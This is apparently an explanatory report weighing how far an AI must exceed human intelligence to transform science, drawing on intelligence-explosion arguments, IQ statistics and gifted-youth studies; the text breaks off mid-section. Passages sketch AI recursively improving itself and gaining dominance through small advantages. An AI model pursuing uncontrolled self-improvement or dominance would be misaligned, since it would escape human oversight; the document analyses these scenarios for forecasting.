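# How far above human intelligence an AI system would need to be to transform science and society

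## What "above human intelligence" means and how it is measured

People disagree about how far above human intelligence an AI system would have to be to transform science and society, and there are three main views. The first is that a small edge is enough, because an AI slightly better at thinking than the best people would improve AI itself, and each improvement would help produce the next. The second is that AI needs no edge, because computers could run a great many copies of a human-level AI, each working much faster than a person. The third is that even an AI far better than any human would have to wait for experiments to finish, hardware to arrive and institutions to act.

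People often mean different things by "smarter than humans". The phrase can refer to an AI that has ideas no human would have, to one that has ordinary ideas in seconds, or to a million ordinary AIs working together. The comparison may be with an average person, the best living specialist or a whole company.

### Quality, speed and copies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave these differences their usual names in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

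The guide's example is finding a fact on the internet. A person who ran at ten times normal speed would find it in about a tenth of the time. Ten people searching side by side would be only a little faster than one, unless they found a clever way to divide the search. The effect of a tenfold gain in quality is harder to predict, since it isn't obvious how to multiply quality by ten. More generally, extra copies help when a job splits into parts, but they spend some of their effort on communicating, and each copy still takes as long to finish its own part. It is therefore easier to substitute speed for copies than the reverse.

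Machines have room to improve in all of these ways. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) estimated that artificial neurons have a millionfold speed advantage over biological ones. He thought that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter more, though their effect is harder to predict. A copied AI also starts with everything the original knew, whereas a human researcher needs decades of schooling. In *From AGI to ASI*, a long study from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) add that operators can pause, back up and restart copies, and that copies can pool what each has learned. They estimate that effective compute (computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms) grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for ten years, about ten billion AI instances could run for every one that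 can run today, which is more than the number of people alive. They also warn that more advanced AIs may each need much more computing power, which would reduce that number.

Because AI can have so much speed and so many copies, this report uses a separate term, "edge", for quality. An AI's edge is how much better it thinks than the best humans at a given kind of work, apart from its speed and number of copies. An AI slightly better at designing experiments than the best living experimenter would have a small edge, but would fall well short of a quality superintelligence.

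Edge and speed overlap somewhat, because an AI that thinks for longer often gets better answers. A rough test is whether the best human could produce the same result with more time. If a leading mathematician could find a certain proof in ten years and an AI finds it in a day, the AI has shown speed. If no mathematician would find it in any realistic amount of time, the AI has an edge.

### Intelligence explosion and superintelligence

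In Bostrom's account, each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. For instance, a large team of fast human-level AIs might design an AI with higher-quality thinking. The idea that AI could improve AI goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.

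Good's definition requires a machine to far surpass the cleverest person at everything, which is a very high bar. But the explosion starts with a single skill, designing machines, and an AI with an edge in that skill alone might be able to start it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, begins *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) with the same paragraph by Good and asks how fast a mind would grow if it kept reinvesting its abilities in improving itself. An intelligence explosion now usually means any fast, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability that comes from AI improving AI.

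Such growth could in principle be faster than exponential. Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time, while in hyperbolic growth each doubling takes less time than the one before, so the curve mathematically reaches infinity at a finite date. Genewein and colleagues point out that frictions in any finite system typically flatten the curve into an S shape long before then, but that nobody knows where the flattening would begin for AI research.

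Superintelligence is the usual name for what an intelligence explosion would produce. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect that far outdoes the ablest people at almost everything, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. His definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom did not regard them as intellects, and they do many things worse than a single brain, such as holding a real-time conversation.

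Google DeepMind currently defines superintelligence by comparison with groups of human experts. In *What comes after AGI?*, a November 2026 essay for the company's DeepMind Institute, Genewein (2026) treats general intelligence as a continuum. The essay describes four paths from AGI (artificial general intelligence) to ASI (artificial superintelligence): larger models and more data, new technological paradigms, better coordination among AI agents, and AI that improves itself. In the working definitions of *From AGI to ASI*, an AGI matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, while an ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts have only the technology of 2010, which prevents them from winning by building a superintelligence first.

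The two ends of this scale are very far apart. The upper half of the human range, from ordinary to best among people who do a given kind of work, lies between them, so an AI could be well past AGI and still be worse than the best humans at every kind of work. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that a system at expert level in every kind of work, but no higher, would also fall between the two ends.

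DeepMind's definition also differs from Bostrom's 1998 definition in that a single ASI may consist of millions of instances working in parallel, so quality, speed and copies all count towards one total. This is reasonable for describing what a system can get done, but it leaves open how much of the total has to come from the edge. Perhaps a vast number of fast expert-level copies could pass the test with no edge at all. That is close to the second of the three answers, so the definition cannot be used to settle how much of an edge is needed.

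### What an IQ score does and does not measure

The most familiar units for differences in human intelligence are IQ points and standard deviations (SDs, the usual measure of spread in a population), and writers on AI often use them too.

IQ began as a ratio. The psychologist William Stern took a child's mental age, meaning the age group whose average score the child matched, divided it by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* gives the example of a six-year-old who scores like an average eight-year-old and so has an IQ of 133. On that scale, an IQ of 200 meant a mental age twice the actual age, as with a five-year-old who scored like an average ten-year-old. The formula fails for adults because average scores level off after adolescence, so everyone's IQ would fall with age.

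Test makers therefore changed to ranks. A modern test compares a person with a sample of people of the same age and finds the share who scored lower. The scorer then looks up the point on a bell curve that has the same share below it, and converts that point to a scale with an average of 100:

IQ = 100 + 15 × z

z is the number of standard deviations (SDs) above the average. Someone who outscores 84% of the sample is one SD above average and gets an IQ of 115. Using 15 points per SD is a convention. *Agreement between clinicians' and care givers' assessment of intelligence in Nigerian children*, which reviews the history, notes that some tests use 16 or 24 instead.

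A person with an IQ of 200 would not be twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 100. Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, explains that IQ points are not units like inches or grams, where zero means none of the quantity being measured. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* (2018) makes the stronger claim that the scores are ordinal at best, meaning they rank people but don't measure the distances between them. If that is right, the difference in ability between 100 and 115 need not equal the difference between 145 and 160.

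The IQ scale does express rarity well. A person who is one in 10,000 scores higher than 99.99% of people, which on a bell curve is about 3.72 SDs above the average. An SD is 15 points and the average is 100, so this person's IQ is about 156. The same calculation puts the best of 8 billion people about 6.3 SDs above the average, at an IQ of about 195.

| Share of people at or above the level | SDs above average | IQ | Expected number among 8 billion |
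|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 1 | 115 | 1.3 billion |
| 1 in 44 | 2 | 130 | 180 million |
| 1 in 740 | 3 | 145 | 11 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.7 | 156 | 800,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.8 | 171 | 8,000 |
| 1 in 8 billion | 6.3 | 195 | 1 |
| 1 in 76 billion | 6.7 | 200 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10²³ | 10 | 250 | effectively none |

The bell curve predicts that about one person in a population ten times the size of today's would have an IQ of 200. On a test with a standard deviation of 24 points, the highest scorer among 8 billion people would score about 252 instead of 195, with no change in ability.

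The lower rows of the table come from arithmetic, and no test could confirm them. Test makers usually set their scales on samples of a few thousand people. A sample of 2,000 would contain on average 0.2 people at the one-in-10,000 level, so usually none, and any score at that level depends on the assumption that the bell curve keeps its shape. Tests also have a top score, which everyone who answers every question correctly shares. Adding harder questions would help only if the test maker could find enough people able to answer some of them, because otherwise there is no way to tell how rare success is. No one knows whether ability follows a bell curve among the top few thousand people in the world.

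"10 SD above human" has no clear meaning on the IQ scale, because IQ scores stand for ranks among people and no rank is higher than first. The phrase also doesn't specify which human is meant. Ten SDs above the average person is an IQ of 250, which is 3.7 SDs beyond the best of 8 billion people. If SDs were equal steps of ability (and there is no good reason to think so), that AI would stand as far above the best person alive as a one-in-10,000 person stands above the average. Ten SDs above the best person would be an IQ of about 345. Some forecasting models state an AI's research skill in SDs, which requires an assumption about how much difference each extra SD makes.

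The Legg–Hutter score, on which Genewein and colleagues base their continuum, is an alternative that avoids ranking people. It is an agent's average performance over every task that a computer could in principle set, with more weight on simpler tasks. In theory it puts people and machines on one scale, but nobody can calculate it, and Genewein and colleagues use it only as a guide to what "more intelligent" ought to mean. They expect the abilities of real systems to be jagged, far above people at some tasks and below them at others, and a single average would not show which kinds of work an AI does better. Comparisons within one kind of work, such as how often one player beats another or how long experts would need to get the same result, are narrower but much easier to interpret.

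### What would count as a transformation

For science, a transformation is a large and lasting rise in the rate of discovery. By late 2026 the AI company OpenAI had used AI to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, a famous problem in mathematics. For mathematics to be transformed, results like this would have to keep coming at several times the old rate. Sustaining the rise is the harder part, because research in a field can demand more effort and money as the field advances. Genewein and colleagues describe a race between what AI adds and these growing demands, and they note that it is hard to measure early on which is growing faster.

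The effects that matter for society are those on economic growth, health and power, meaning who can impose decisions on others. Scientific discovery can increase without much effect on these. A new drug, for example, extends lives only after it has been tested in trials and manufactured. Society can also change without an increase in discovery. Genewein and colleagues expect some degree of "cognitive industrialization", the large-scale automation of thinking work, even if the best AI systems stop improving. They assume that the computing cost of a fixed job falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold yearly fall, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost a little under $1,000 in ten years. Wages and the balance of power could change as a result, even if AI systems had no advantage over the best humans.

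The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI may prove to be a "normal technology". As Genewein and colleagues describe that outcome, AI would have profound effects, but they would be no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone, and slow enough for societies to adapt without great disruption. To count as transforming society, AI would need to have clearly larger or faster effects than these.

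## Arguments that a small edge would be enough, and the objections

The argument that a small edge over human intelligence could be enough to transform science and society goes back to Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In it, he reasoned that if people designed a machine better than themselves at designing machines, it could design a machine better than itself. This accounts for one round of improvement, but Good did not explain why later rounds should go as well as the first.

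The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied the missing steps. His starting point is an AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, by any margin at all. His end point is an AI at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. Slightly simplified, the argument runs:

1. Someone builds an AI that is more intelligent than its designers by some amount, δ.
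2. Increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, so this AI can build a successor that is better again by at least δ, and so can each successor.
3. AIs that can build such successors will do so, unless a disaster, a ban or a lack of motivation prevents it.
4. Enough steps of δ add up to superintelligence.

If all four premises are true, the first AI with an edge over humans leads to superintelligence, however small that edge (δ) is. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and stipulating that superintelligence means, say, 100 times human intelligence. If each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, reaching that level would take 49 generations. At 1%, it would take 463. A smaller edge would delay superintelligence, perhaps by much longer, but would not prevent it.

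### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers calls the second premise the "proportionality thesis", and he thinks it is the most promising place to attack the argument. In his example of how it might fail, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Those gains compound to a total of about 21%. The first AI would have an edge and its descendants would have a somewhat larger one, but there would be no explosion.

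A lot depends on how each gain compares with the one before. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The average number of new neutrons each neutron produced is called k. The reaction levels off if k is below 1 and grows by itself if k is above 1. Fermi's pile ran at a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Chalmers's halving gains correspond to a k of 0.5.

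Yudkowsky uses k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes in a nuclear pile, only as a metaphor for the return on reinvested thinking. Adding bricks to a pile can make its reaction self-sustaining because each brick raises k, while starting with more neutrons makes no difference. Similarly, a larger edge over human intelligence would matter if it raised the return on further improvement. Anyone who thinks a small edge is enough has to show that this return is already high enough just above human level for improvement to sustain itself, and that is what the dispute is about.

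Chalmers's main evidence that a small edge would be enough is one example, Alan Turing. Chalmers suggests that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet enough to produce a computer rather than nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show whether returns would stay high after dozens of rounds of improvement. Thorstad also doubts that the difference was small, or that it was a difference in intelligence. He thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent but much worse at designing computers.

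Chalmers can answer the last point, because his argument doesn't need general intelligence. It would work with any ability that can be used to produce more of itself, such as programming, so long as other abilities that people care about rise with it. An edge in one kind of work could then be enough to start with. This doesn't answer Thorstad's objection about timing. I. J. Good's "unquestionably" also looks too strong on any reading.

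### How fast the returns might shrink

Ed Felten, a computer scientist, gave a specific form to the worry about diminishing returns in a post for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University. His example is computer chess. For more than 30 years, hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially, while the Elo ratings of chess programs (the standard measure of playing strength) rose in nearly a straight line. Felten asks what would happen if designing AI were like this, so that the speed of improvement depended only on the logarithm of the designer's intelligence:

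dI/dt = c × log I

Here I is the AI's intelligence, t is time and c is a constant. To double its speed of improvement, the AI would have to square its intelligence, because log(I²) is twice log I. Over a long time T, its intelligence would grow roughly as T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth.

If each generation takes a fixed time, the proportionality thesis makes the speed of improvement proportional to the system's intelligence, I. In the model from Bostrom's 2014 book, as Thorstad describes it, the speed is proportional to I², because a more intelligent AI applies more design effort and also finds each further improvement easier.

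| Speed of improvement proportional to | Speed at I = 100 compared with I = 10 | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| log I (Felten) | 2 times | barely faster than a straight line |
| I (Chalmers) | 10 times | exponential |
| I² (Bostrom) | 100 times | reaches infinity at a finite date |

With Bostrom's numbers, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. He justifies this growth rule by supposing that AI's ability had been doubling every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with the historical growth in the number of transistors on a chip (Moore's law). Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, since by 2014 it took about 18 times as much research as in 1971 to keep the transistor count growing at the same rate.

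Felten's rule isn't well supported either, because an Elo rating already works like a logarithm. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor. A straight line in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. It isn't obvious whether an AI's skill as a designer should be measured in something like rating points or something like odds, and chess results don't settle the question. Chalmers anticipated this problem, noting that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails.

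Besides chess, Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power also brought linear gains in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that are left are always the hardest to catch. Drug companies, for example, got more than 40 approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. AIs that took over the research would still face the harder problems that are left.

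I think these points seriously weaken the idea that Thorstad is arguing against, an intelligence explosion that runs through many orders of magnitude. They do less to weaken the idea that a small edge could transform science. Thorstad says that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". He also objects that bottlenecks would limit progress. If AI could speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but could not speed up the rest, the whole process would become at most ten times faster. But ten times the usual rate of discovery would still be a transformation by any ordinary standard.

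The fishing comparison also leaves out that the number of researchers can grow. Transistor counts kept growing because the industry kept hiring researchers, and AI that does AI research would add to the supply in the same way. Genewein and colleagues describe this race, and forecasters try to judge its outcome from measured returns to AI research.

### What the evolution of the brain implies

Yudkowsky's reply to logarithmic returns is that human ancestors should have run into them, and apparently didn't. His argument can be put like this:

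1. Natural selection improved the brains of human ancestors by trial and error, and its method did not change along the way.
2. The later improvements did not take much longer than the earlier ones.
3. So intelligence did not become steeply harder to improve as it approached the human level, and there is no known reason why it should start to do so just above it.
4. An AI can use each improvement to look for the next one, which evolution could not do.

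The conclusion is that an AI able to make real improvements to itself would speed up rather than level off.

To support the second premise, Yudkowsky compares the roughly 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* with the 1.8 million years from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. He admits that the choice of markers is arbitrary and that nobody has measured the size of the two steps. But brain size grew at a steady or slightly increasing rate over the whole period. Brains also use a lot of energy, about a fifth of the body's total in humans. If extra thinking had stopped being useful, brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient. Instead, they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

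He also draws on population genetics. A mutation that raises an animal's reproductive success by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading to the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. For a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the time is about 875 generations. If each new improvement to the brain had brought only a tiny benefit, most would have died out and the brain would have stopped improving.

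The fossil record rules out a collapse in the reproductive benefits of greater intelligence, but those benefits don't measure how much intelligence increased. If early humans competed for mates by being slightly cleverer than their rivals, a very small gain in intelligence could have brought a large reproductive advantage. Yudkowsky allows for this, and for the likelihood that selection for intelligence grew stronger over time. Both would make progress look easier than it was, but he considers them too weak to reverse the conclusion. It seems to me that the fossil record is evidence against very steeply diminishing returns, where each step is ten times harder than the last, but provides little evidence about milder ones.

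A bigger problem is that humans may owe their lead over chimpanzees to language, a gain that can happen only once. Language lets people pass on what they learn, so billions of people can build on it over centuries. If that explains most of the difference, a slightly better brain might bring no comparable leap. Yudkowsky takes this objection seriously, but answers that human communication is still poor and that AIs might copy complete skills from one to another. He also thinks it would be odd if so young a species had already passed every important threshold.

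That may well be right, but copying skills between AIs is an advantage of software over brains, and an AI could have it without thinking any better than a person. So this reply supports the importance of having many connected copies, but gives little support to the claim that a small edge in intelligence would be enough.

Yudkowsky's upper bound for what an intelligence explosion requires is an AI equivalent of John von Neumann, the mathematician whom many colleagues considered the cleverest person they had met, running faster and in greater numbers than any group of human AI designers. If that AI couldn't build something better than itself, he argues, people couldn't either. His median guess is that an explosion would start "significantly" below this level. On that estimate, the AI would need no edge over the ablest humans in quality of thought, and could even be worse, because its speed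 and numbers would make up for the shortfall. Yudkowsky says the estimate rests mostly on ignorance and shouldn't be given much weight.

### How wide the human range is

Yudkowsky presents a better-known argument as a diagram. His essay *My Childhood Role Model* describes the version he uses in lectures, a long horizontal line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left-hand end. The last two almost touch because their brains have the same parts in the same arrangement, with perhaps a few minor genetic differences, whereas the chimpanzee's brain differs much more. The argument is that if such a small difference in design separates an ordinary person from Einstein, AI developers should need only a small improvement to cross the whole human range, and another like it to far surpass Einstein.

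When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". But he and Yudkowsky may have had different scales in mind. Einstein belongs next to everyone else on a scale of brain designs, but not on a scale of what people can do in physics.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* distinguishes these scales and argues that the human range is wide on the second. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored nothing while someone scored 100. Human bodies are nearly identical in design, yet the fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. Machines took decades to cross the human range in chess and Go, which is hard to reconcile with a narrow range.

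*Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Katja Grace, 2015) describes a more basic flaw in the step from "human brains are similar" to "improving on them is easy". Every generation brings new mutations. Most of those that have any effect are harmful, and natural selection removes the harmful ones only gradually. If many of them affect the brain, people will differ a lot in intelligence simply because some carry more damage than others. The cleverest people might just have less damaged copies of the same design as everyone else. These differences would exist however hard it was to design a better brain.

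Grace's analogy is a yard full of rocket cars. Some go at hundreds of miles per hour, while others barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. Fixing a broken one may take an afternoon. But someone whose home-made car has just caught up with the slowest of them needs much more than an afternoon to match the fastest, because almost all of the design work is still to do. Similarly, she points out that AI passed the level of a dead human long ago, and that a dead brain can look very much like a living one.

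A reader objected in the comments that computers might quickly become better versions of the same design. Grace replied that the best current AI is by definition the best anyone has made, so it would be strange for it to be a broken version of something good. This is perhaps less clear for systems that learn, because a badly trained network can fall short of what its design allows. Still, her main point stands that variation among people is very weak evidence about whether improvement is easy or hard, because we would expect to see it in either case.

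Even without this flaw, the diagram would mostly support a claim about how quickly an AI could go from a small edge to a large one. It doesn't show how much an AI could do while its edge was still small.

### The argument from Einstein

Another argument does address that, and it starts from the achievements of the very best people:

1. Ability roughly follows a bell curve, so the ablest person is only slightly ahead of the next few.
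2. Einstein achieved far more than other leading physicists, some of whom must have been nearly as able.
3. So around Einstein's level, a small increase in ability brings a very large increase in achievement.

An AI slightly more intelligent than Einstein would then be able to do extraordinary things. The first premise is stronger than it may sound, because if intelligence followed a bell curve all the way up, the smartest of 8 billion people would on average be only about 0.15 standard deviations, or a little over two IQ points, ahead of the second smartest.

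The second premise also has some support. In 1905, while working at the Swiss patent office, Einstein published the special theory of relativity, the equivalence of mass and energy, and explanations of Brownian motion and the photoelectric effect. In Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, the software engineer Steve Newman reports that physicists generally think someone else would have reached special relativity before long, because the experimental evidence was already there. No observation of the time required general relativity, however, and without Einstein it might have come much later.

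People raise two main objections to this argument. One is that a slight lead at the frontier of knowledge always looks like a leap. A physicist who sees the answer a year before everyone else gets all the credit for it, and a list of discoveries doesn't record how close the others were. For example, Max Planck introduced packets of energy in 1900 to explain the radiation from hot objects. Einstein took a large step when he treated light itself as coming in packets, but he was building on Planck's idea.

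The other objection is that easy discoveries run out. The world has several times as many people as in 1905, and far more of them study physics, so a number of people of Einstein's ability should be working today. Yet physics has not had another year of discoveries like 1905. Progress that took only a small lead in intelligence then may take a much larger one today.

One reply is that Einstein's advantage was not only intelligence but also a willingness to work on risky, unfashionable problems and to doubt what everyone else accepted. Modern research careers may discourage both, so today's physicists could be missing easy discoveries. But this reply keeps the conclusion by giving up the third premise, because if Einstein's success came from an unusual combination of traits, it isn't evidence that a small increase in intelligence was responsible. If the choice of problem counts as part of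 intelligence, Einstein may have been far ahead of his rivals rather than slightly ahead.

I think the main weakness of the argument is that the bell curve is only an assumption at the very top of the range. If the real distribution has a longer tail, Einstein could have had a large lead in ability, and his record would suggest that large achievements need a large edge.

The argument may also not carry over to AI. Evolution never selected people for theoretical physics, so small accidents of brain development might make an enormous difference to how good someone is at it. AI developers do train their systems for abstract reasoning, and they may already have made most of the easy gains.

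### How small advantages compound

Newman suggests how a small difference in ability could become a large difference in results. People do a complex job by splitting it into parts, and the parts into smaller parts. A weaker programmer might make a plan with twice as many steps and take twice as long over each, so the job takes four times as long. Large projects have many more than two levels, and the losses multiply at each one.

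Newman illustrates the value of a good plan with an old puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles per hour, while a fly goes back and forth between them at 15 miles per hour until they meet. Most people who try to work out how far the fly travels end up adding an infinite series of shorter and shorter trips. It is quicker to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. According to a well-known story, von Neumann answered at once, and when the questioner assumed he knew the trick, von Neumann said he had summed the series. Newman admits he isn't sure how this affects his theory, but the story does illustrate that enough speed can make up for a worse plan.

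The same multiplication applies to mistakes. If a task has 50 steps and a single error ruins it, a worker who gets each step right with probability p will finish the task with probability p⁵⁰, assuming the errors are independent. Raising p from 90% to 98% raises the chance of finishing from about 0.5% to about 36%, which is about 70 times as high.

| Reliability per step | Success in a 50-step task | Success if each step can be checked and retried once | Length of task with a 50% chance of success |
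|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 61% | 7 steps |
| 98% | 36% | 98% | 34 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | over 99.9% | about 690 steps |

The third column shows that the advantage of 98% over 90% falls from 70 times to about 1.6 times if the worker can tell when a step has gone wrong and retry it once. With unlimited retries both workers always finish, and the weaker one needs only about 9% more attempts. So an edge in reliability matters little in work that can be checked quickly and dependably, such as a proof that a computer verifies line by line. It matters much more when an error stays hidden or can't be undone. A bad choice of research direction, for example, may take years to show.

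It is also debatable whether going from 90% to 98% is a small gain. It means making a fifth as many mistakes, which someone who measures ability by error rate might call a big edge. This doesn't change the arithmetic, but the claim that a small edge would be enough depends partly on calling this gain small.

Newman doesn't conclude that a small edge would set off a sudden explosion. He expects talent to matter most in complex and novel work. AI research involves plenty of that, but also a lot of routine work and long waits for expensive training runs. He can't say whether a superintelligent AI would be three times as productive as people at AI development or a thousand times. It would be three if progress comes from a steady series of small results that each depend on the one before, but it could be a thousand if human researchers keep missing breakthroughs already implicit in their data.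 He expects the period when AI is modestly better than people to be messy and to last years, if not decades.

### Whether intelligence is the limit at all

Another of Newman's examples is a crane operator, who can't work faster than the crane. François Chollet, an AI researcher and the creator of the programming library Keras, makes a much more general claim. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". He sees the brain as one part of a system that also includes a body, other people and a culture, and he thinks most human ability is stored outside brains. If he is right, an AI that improved only its own thinking would soon be limited by everything else.

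Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) answers that big gaps in thinking ability have gone together with big gaps in the power to shape the environment, as they do between humans and chimpanzees. A chimpanzee can't use a library, and Yudkowsky argues elsewhere that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could pass skills directly from brain to brain. Human culture depends on human brains as much as human brains depend on culture. But the gap between humans and chimpanzees is enormous, and Chollet could accept all of this and still deny that a slightly better brain would gain much from the same library.

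*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that a small edge could be enough, citing the Spanish conquistadors, whose relatively small advantages in technology and strategy brought dominance. This example seems to me to support Chollet better. The Spanish were about as intelligent as the people they conquered, but they differed in what their society had given them and in the diseases they carried. If knowledge and equipment can matter this much between equally intelligent groups, then an AI's edge in thinking may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a large advantage.

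Chollet's objection is weaker against an AI that starts with access to human civilisation's books, software and laboratories, because it would not have to rebuild the environment its intelligence depends on. It would still have to wait for new experiments and new machines, and some fields involve much more of this waiting than others.

### What argument leaves to measurement

We can only find the value of k by studying AI research itself, because it depends on how much better an AI gets at design with each gain in intelligence and on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find. The argument from Einstein needs different evidence. Researchers have followed people with very high test scores for decades to see whether extra ability stops improving results somewhere below the top of the human range. If it does, there is little reason to expect much from a small step beyond that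 range. It would also help to know how much a field loses when one of its best scientists dies or moves away, since the loss should be smaller if other scientists could have made the same discoveries.

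## What people with very high test scores go on to achieve

Many people believe that intelligence stops mattering once a person has enough of it, an idea psychologists call the threshold hypothesis. Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter's *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis* gives the usual version, in which higher scores no longer go with greater achievement above an IQ of about 120, a level one person in 11 reaches.

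Scholars often credit the idea to the psychologist J. P. Guilford, who later failed to find support for it (Wai and Brown, 2021, *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*). It has remained popular anyway. In a 2005 letter in the journal *Science*, 79 university administrators and researchers said there was little evidence that people with the very highest test scores have more successful scientific careers.

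It is hard to test fairly whether differences in ability still affect achievement among very able people. Ordinary school tests can't tell a very able child from an extraordinarily able one, because both answer nearly every question correctly. Researchers also have to measure rare achievements, such as patents, because achievements that all able people reach can't separate them either. They need large samples and have to wait decades for the results. The psychologists Lubinski and Benbow (2021) list these requirements in *Intellectual Precocity*. They argue that earlier studies seemed to find a threshold above which more ability made no difference only because those studies failed to meet these requirements.

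### Giving twelve-year-olds a college entrance exam

The psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Because easy tests can't tell top students apart, he gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an American college entrance exam for students four or five years older. Few of them had formally studied algebra, so they had to reason through problems that older students learn to solve in class. Children in the top 3% on a school test had about the same spread of SAT scores as high school students, so the SAT could distinguish among them.

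Lubinski and Benbow's *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* describes five cohorts with more than 5,000 members in total. A score of 390 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT put a child in about the top 1% for their age, and 700 in the top one in 10,000. The top 1% starts at an IQ of about 135, so all of these children were well above the supposed threshold.

In *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) followed 1,243 boys and 732 girls from the first two cohorts to age 33. They compared the top quarter in mathematics scores, who averaged 620, with the bottom quarter, who averaged 455. The top quarter had more doctorates in mathematics and science, more patents and more tenured posts at the top 50 American universities. If differences in IQ above 120 didn't matter, the two groups should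 have done equally well.

The doctorates of the men in the first three cohorts give an idea of the size of the effect:

| Selected as | Average maths score at 12–13 | Any doctorate by 33 | Doctorate in maths, engineering, computing or physical science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 537 | 26% | 5.6% |
| Top 1 in 200 | 567 | 31% | 13.1% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 729 | 50% | 28.0% |

From the top row to the bottom, the share with any doctorate doubles, but the share with a doctorate in a mathematical subject rises fivefold. The women's figures show a similar rise in doctorates overall, but only 24 women in the third cohort had a maths score of 700. Differences between the cohorts could explain some of these increases. Most of the first cohort grew up in Maryland, while the third came from all over the United States and took the test about ten years later. For this reason, Wai and colleagues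 compared people within the same cohort.

Lubinski and Benbow also report that, in summer programmes, adolescents who scored 500 could learn a full year's high school course in three weeks, while those who scored 700 could learn at least twice as much in the same time. This is a more direct measure of what the extra ability does, and it is unusual because it gives a ratio of amounts learned rather than a ranking. However, learning known material quickly is different from discovering something new.

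Lubinski and Benbow also claim that the top 1% contains more than a third of the whole range of ability, because its IQs run from about 137 to over 200. This claim is much less secure, because it treats IQ points as equal steps, which they probably aren't. The figure of 137 also implies a scale with 16 points per SD, on which the bell curve predicts only one or two people alive with an IQ of 200. The SMPY results don't depend on this claim, since they only require that the SAT ranks the children correctly.

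### The top one in 10,000

*Top 1 in 10,000* (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001) followed 320 members of the third cohort for ten years and found that they were pursuing doctorates at more than 50 times the usual rate. *Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) tracked the same people to age 38.

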